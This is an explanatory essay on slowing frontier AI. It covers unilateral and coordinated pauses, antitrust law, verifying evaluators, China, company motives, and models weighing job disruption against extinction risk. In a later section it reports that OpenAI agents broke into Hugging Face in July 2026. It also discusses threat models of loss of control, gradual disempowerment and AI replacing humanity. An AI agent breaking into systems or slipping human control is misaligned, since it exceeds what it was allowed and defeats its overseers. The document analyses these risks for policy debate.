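A leading developer that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If it is two months ahead and waits six weeks, the frontier advances six weeks later and the developer keeps a two-week lead. If it waits six months, its rival catches up after two, so the frontier is delayed by only two months. The same limit applies to a country. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so an American slowdown longer than that would give China the lead unless China slowed too.

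Rivals might also copy the leader's restraint. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and others adopt it to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but doubts the "race to the top" strategy, because a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes others to race.

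The clearest success so far is OpenAI's promise to admit independent evaluators, which came within hours of Anthropic's. Admitting evaluators slows a company only slightly. A long delay slows it much more, and other developers have less reason to imitate it. Anthropic's shares did rise 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of it.

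### Whether competition law allows an agreement

A shared slowdown would avoid the problem of a leader slowing down alone, but competitors who agree to limit what they sell usually break American antitrust law. In September, customers filed a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

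Good motives are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. Accepting such a defence would also carry risks. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A rule that let competitors delay technology whenever they mentioned safety could have protected them.

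AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts for their views for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

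Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do together. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than agreeing to release nothing before June.

Legislation avoids most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. Amodei's September essay relied on coordination between companies, some of which he admitted would be legally difficult. His November proposals would have the government impose the limits, so they would need support from Congress and the president, unlike an agreement between six companies.

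### How rivals could check each other

A promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, and limits on large training runs are easier to check than some others. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months, if each ran at 40% of its top speed. A site that size draws roughly 40 megawatts, so another country would very likely notice it, and the chip sales would also leave records.

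Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. More efficient algorithms would also make cheating easier. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, after four years about 370 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same three months. An agreement that relied on spotting large data centres would therefore need stricter limits every year.

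A waiting period is even harder to check from outside, because it restricts what a company's own researchers do with a model they already have. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. An evaluator who can read internal messages and see which jobs are running has a fair chance of noticing if the company starts using a model to build its successor two weeks before the waiting period ends.

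In June, two Anthropic leaders, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that a coordinated pause or slowdown would give the world time to adjust (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that they loosely compared it to arms control over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed.

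That precedent is only partly encouraging. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But those inspectors watched for large objects leaving through a gate, whereas checking that an AI laboratory was observing a waiting period would mean letting foreigners see its most valuable secrets. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

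### China

Those who think rivalry makes restraint futile usually argue that if America slows, China will catch up, and Americans will face the same disruption from AI they don't control. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the company was right to give a warning but understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

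China's shortage of computing power gives the United States some room to slow down. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but the causes of the gap apply across China. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

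American restrictions may widen the gap. Since November, companies have needed a US licence to supply Chinese firms with significant computing power from advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely. But China is adapting. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports that Huawei chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models.

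An American slowdown might slow China as well. US agencies accuse several Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. To the extent that these companies rely on distillation to keep up, slower progress in American models would give them less to learn from. People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors.

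The case for negotiating also rests on what Chinese officials say they fear. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. These statements could be sincere, or they could be meant to encourage Americans to slow down. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

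A deal would also be harder to negotiate because freezing both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead. China would probably want chips or some other concession in return, but American supporters of pacing mostly want to restrict its access to chips further. Amodei and Mowshowitz both favour tighter export controls alongside a slower pace, since a longer lead would let American companies wait longer.

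Lifland would put the agreement first. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The risk is that China could use the pause to catch up while it talked, but the computing gap means a pause of a few months would probably not be enough for China to overtake the United States.

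Rivals therefore seem able to negotiate restraint, but they are far from agreeing to it. The United States could probably manage a short slowdown without any agreement. A slowdown lasting years would do more for displaced workers but would require China's cooperation, while automation taxes and sector rules would not.

### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies asking for a slower pace are the ones leading. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold them in November, raising $81 billion, 11 days before it announced the delay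 in training.

Karpf's most specific criticism is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and fines can be severe. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of that will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators who are paid better by the AI industry's own investors won't be independent. He thinks the evaluators would resemble the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

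Others distrust the request for an antitrust exemption in particular. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. An agreement to release fewer new models could let every member charge more for its old ones. It would also leave a few companies with powerful systems that only they could use.

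Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, and parts of its lead, for safety. Some of his November proposals are better evidence for his case. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and would keep companies liable for harm even when they complied with it. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would ask for the opposite. The waiting period also most burdens whichever company has the best model, which is often Anthropic. The rules would spare companies far from the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small start-up, but one that began to threaten the leaders would face the full burden just as it caught up.

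His plan would also give the evaluators legal backing, as Karpf wanted, but it would not stop them from hoping for a job at the company they inspect. Bank regulators face the same problem, and American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they supervised.

Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented when other technology leaders backed Amodei in September. Nvidia sells chips used to develop AI, and slower development would require fewer of them.

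## How social disruption compares with catastrophe as a reason to slow

People who want AI to slow down often cite both social disruption and catastrophe, but disagree about which should decide policy. Some give priority to catastrophe because nobody can recover from extinction. Others prefer to act on present and near-term harms, which people can observe and try to fix. Still others consider disruption and catastrophe one problem, because an economy and a state that no longer need people might stop serving them.

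| | Social disruption | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Mild forms have begun; severe forms are uncertain | Estimates run from negligible to almost certain |
| Scale | Many livelihoods, some elections and institutions | Everyone alive, and perhaps all later generations |
| Reversibility | Partial, over years or decades | None, after extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Evidence | Payroll records, past automation, experiments | Theory, laboratory tests, a few incidents |
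| Compensation | Possible, though governments often fail to pay | Impossible |
| Slowdown it supports | Gradual adoption over many years | Limits on frontier development until systems are safe |

### Small risks and long delays

The case for putting catastrophe first often starts from how long humanity could last. If humanity would survive another billion years by avoiding extinction from AI, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds ten million years of survival on average, while a ten-year delay loses ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve.

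On this reasoning, only a slowdown's effect on the risk of catastrophe counts, while unemployment and the cures that a delay would postpone hardly matter. The argument therefore helps supporters of a slowdown less than it first appears to, because a clumsy pause that raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be as bad as a delay of 100,000 years.

The billion-year figure also depends on humanity being safe from everything else. If wars, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a combined 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would last about 1,000 more years on average. A percentage point of AI risk would then be worth ten years, the same as the delay.

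### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett objects that the argument treats AI like an asteroid that would kill everyone and leave nothing behind, when AIs that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own. Their lives might matter as much as ours, so a utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally, whatever their species, can't assume that the whole future would be lost.

Barnett accepts that someone could fill this gap, for example by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or would create less of value than people. He complains that supporters of delay rarely do so, and concludes that most of them rely on a preference for the human species. He also thinks it would be terrible for AI to kill the people alive today. But if their deaths are the main concern, he argues, the deaths a delay would cause count too.

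He illustrates this with a 2% risk of extinction that a ten-year pause would cut to 1%. The pause would save about 82 million lives on average, which is 1% of the world's population. But about 68 million people would die in each of the ten years, and if AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

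The result depends heavily on how many of those deaths AI could prevent, and how soon. If it could prevent one in twenty, the ten-year pause would lead to 34 million deaths and prevent 82 million.

Uncertainty about AI minds also weakens the point about asteroids. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth as much as a human one or nothing at all. Replacement by AI would then destroy half the expected value of the future instead of all of it, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of five million years. Barnett replies that an AI civilisation could equally be worth more than ours. Many of his critics care about humanity's survival for its own sake, which he regards as a legitimate preference, though not a utilitarian one.

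### How much risk growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* in 2024, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it while

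value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The left-hand side therefore starts at 6, which is below 10, so society should begin using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the left-hand side rises. Society should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

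How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling your consumption is worth the same to you whether you are rich or poor. If γ is 2, doubling is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With today's consumption set at c = 1, the left-hand side is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, and it reaches 10 at about 55 times today's consumption. When γ is 2, the left-hand side is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 at only 1.57 times today's consumption.

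| γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

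His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and lets AI save lives as well as raise incomes. The next table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
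|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, so even economic growth that led to infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction from AI. Medical advances that lengthen lives would justify a much larger risk, because the added years directly offset those that extinction would take away.

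Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which is the main reason to pause. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a choice of how long to pause, and a correction from August 2025 reports that some pauses are worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people would consider extinction worse, and Jones notes that this view could justify more caution.

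Jones doesn't model unemployment, but his assumptions allow a rough comparison between it and extinction risk. If γ is 2, permanently halving an average American's consumption removes a sixth of the value of that person's remaining life. One percentage point of extinction risk is then about as bad as permanently halving the consumption of 6% of the population. If those people had 40 years left to live and their consumption recovered after five, their loss would be equivalent to only about an eighth of a percentage point of extinction risk. A permanent collapse in many people's incomes could be as serious as a modest extinction risk, but a temporary slump would be much less serious. This comparison counts only people alive today and ignores any gains from AI to those whose consumption doesn't fall.

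### Risky surgery

Bostrom has since examined the question for existing people only. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

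(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk, the best delay in his models is usually a few years at most. It is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow rate, because people don't need to wait long if safety improves very quickly, and waiting reduces the risk little if safety hardly improves. Caring less about the distant future generally favours a longer wait, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

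*Full speed ahead*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, rejects his conclusions as accelerationism, which its author finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Averaging life expectancies can also make a terrible gamble look attractive. If there is a 90% chance that everybody dies, the average can still be high because people would live enormously long lives in the other 10% of cases. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less weight to each extra year of life.

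Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, which explains most of the difference from his 2003 argument. Lost jobs would barely affect either calculation, because a decade of unemployment is short compared with 1,400 years of life, let alone a billion years of human history.

### Harms that people can observe

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, quotes the editorial as calling for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Observable harms do have the practical advantage that a government can run trials of its remedies, which it can't do for human extinction. For example, it can tax automation in some regions and compare what happens to workers there and elsewhere.

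The reply relies on the standard risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An airline investigates a fault that might bring down one flight in a million, even if most passengers complain about late departures.

The harms that economists have observed so far are also too small to make a strong case for slowing AI. Fewer young people are getting certain office jobs, but it is unclear how much AI has contributed. Mass unemployment is still a forecast. It has better precedents than extinction does, since researchers have followed workers through earlier waves of automation and imports. But someone who dismisses every speculative harm would also have to dismiss most of the argument from disruption.

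Estimates of the risk of extinction are much harder to check, because there are no past cases to count. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Bostrom says the campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard doom as almost certain.

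In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which moved the debate towards loss of control. The incident showed that a company can temporarily lose control of its agents, a possibility critics could previously treat as hypothetical. People could still investigate and correct what had gone wrong, and nothing showed that agents could resist a determined effort to stop them or would want to kill anyone. The break-in is good evidence for stronger containment and oversight, but weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction.

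### From lost jobs to lost political power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case that disruption and catastrophe are one problem. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves gradually and no AI plots to take over.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that economies and governments can't function without human work. A king who needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them alive and reasonably loyal, even if he never holds an election. AI could remove that need in several steps:

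1. Firms replace workers with AI because it costs less and their competitors are doing the same. Wages shrink as a share of national income.
2. Households have less to spend relative to the rest of the economy, so businesses have less reason to make what they want. Consumer spending is now about 70% of American GDP.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI companies' profits and less from wages. They then have less to gain from a healthy, educated population.
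4. Governments also use AI in offices, police forces and armies. An official or soldier can refuse an order, and a strike can stop a government from working, but only while the government depends on human staff.
5. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain their effects. The companies that profit from AI spend some of their money on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them earn more.

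The main precedent for steps 3 to 5 is the rentier state, which funds itself with income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such governments can often ignore public opinion and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

In the milder outcome, people are wealthy but decide little. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and this slow change could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at about 50%. His estimate is a personal judgement and is far higher than the median in the survey of researchers.

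On this argument, even a generous basic income would not fully compensate people who lose work. A clerk could receive as much as she used to earn and still lose the power to strike or resign. She would also depend for her income on a state that no longer relied on her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution may move the problem from the economy to the government.

Early evidence on wages could be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model adapted from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages in the late 2020s would be consistent with both a healthy labour market and the period before such a collapse.

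### Many small failures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way social harm could lead to catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligence causes catastrophe, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

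Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has destroyed trust in the news, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional wars grow into larger ones. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation by itself, but together they leave it unable to recover from the blackout.

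Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is a mixed precedent, though, because governments kept functioning and most economies recovered within a few years. Her account shows how harms could combine but gives little idea of how likely that is.

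The two accounts also lead to different remedies. In Kasirzadeh's example, society breaks down, so stronger power grids and better emergency planning would help. In gradual disempowerment, society could keep running while people lose their influence over it, so a more reliable power grid would not help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both as gradual loss of control. Its diagram starts with AI taking people's jobs and ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper suggests managing the risk by controlling how AI enters society and by meeting people's basic needs.

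### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. In real societies, people notice, organise and fight back, and this changes the course of technologies. Signs of this already include the data-centre projects that local opposition has stopped and the prominence of AI in the midterm elections.

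Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and culture that people would need to resist. So far, opposition has stopped construction more often than it has stopped firms from using AI, which gives some support to their pessimism. But voters have only begun to treat AI as an important issue.

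Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers and soldiers, and that most workers expect to become pensioners. Norway is harder for them to explain, because it has remained democratic despite its large oil revenues. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state no longer depends on taxpayers. If so, extra time before AI replaces most workers could be very valuable, provided countries used it to strengthen their institutions.

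Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a crisis, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. In the same way, a government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence might attack, even if the belief was false. Slowing development could calm such fears, but warnings that AI is about to become uncontrollable could spread them.

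### Where the two arguments conflict

Suppose an AI company trains a model that could do most of an accountant's job, and decides to keep it for internal use. Accountants keep their jobs, and the rest of the economy has more time to prepare. But inside the company, thousands of copies of the model help build its successor, with access to the computers that train it. The danger of losing control is as great as if the company had released the model, and may be greater because fewer outsiders can study it for faults. The company also gains a powerful tool that nobody else has, which should worry people who fear concentrated power.

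Releasing a safe model could disrupt society without adding to the risk of losing control of AI. If a company proved beyond doubt that a model would always follow human instructions, someone worried only about loss of control would have no reason to hold it back, but accountants whose work it automated would still lose their jobs. An automation tax would protect some of them, but it would not reduce the risk from models that the company uses for its own research.

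Preventing catastrophe and protecting workers can also require different timing. In Bostrom's models, the best schedule is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The pause gives safety researchers time to work on the system that matters most. But this could be one of the worst schedules for workers, because several years of improvements might reach employers all at once when the pause ended. Workers would be better off if employers adopted AI slowly and steadily, even if laboratories kept developing better models.

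The two groups would also disagree about when a slowdown should end. People worried about catastrophe could support resuming development as soon as there was good evidence of safety, whether that took six months or thirty years, while people worried about jobs would want to wait until displaced workers could find other work.

A short pause in frontier development or better methods of making individual models safe would only postpone gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without a sudden advance or a disobedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AIs may own. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each one gives up some of AI's benefits, so whoever evades it gains an advantage. A country that kept people in its courts and army might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. They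 say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

A sustained slowdown in frontier development would help somewhat with all of these problems if it also covered the models that companies use internally. Even then, models already on sale could still replace people.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the participants then rated various risks.

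The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

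In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi said that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The experiments support this for readers' opinions shortly after seeing a few headlines. They don't test whether discussion of extinction takes up parliamentary time or research money that would otherwise go to present harms. The main proposals for pacing in 2026 contain almost nothing about employment, as one would expect if concern about catastrophe were crowding out other concerns. But AI safety researchers might have left employment out anyway.

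Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win support for a slowdown. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that such talk has not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to picture it happening to them. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

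Campaigners who fear extinction have a reason to talk about jobs, but doing so could backfire. A government could satisfy voters worried about work by taxing automation and paying for retraining, without slowing frontier development.
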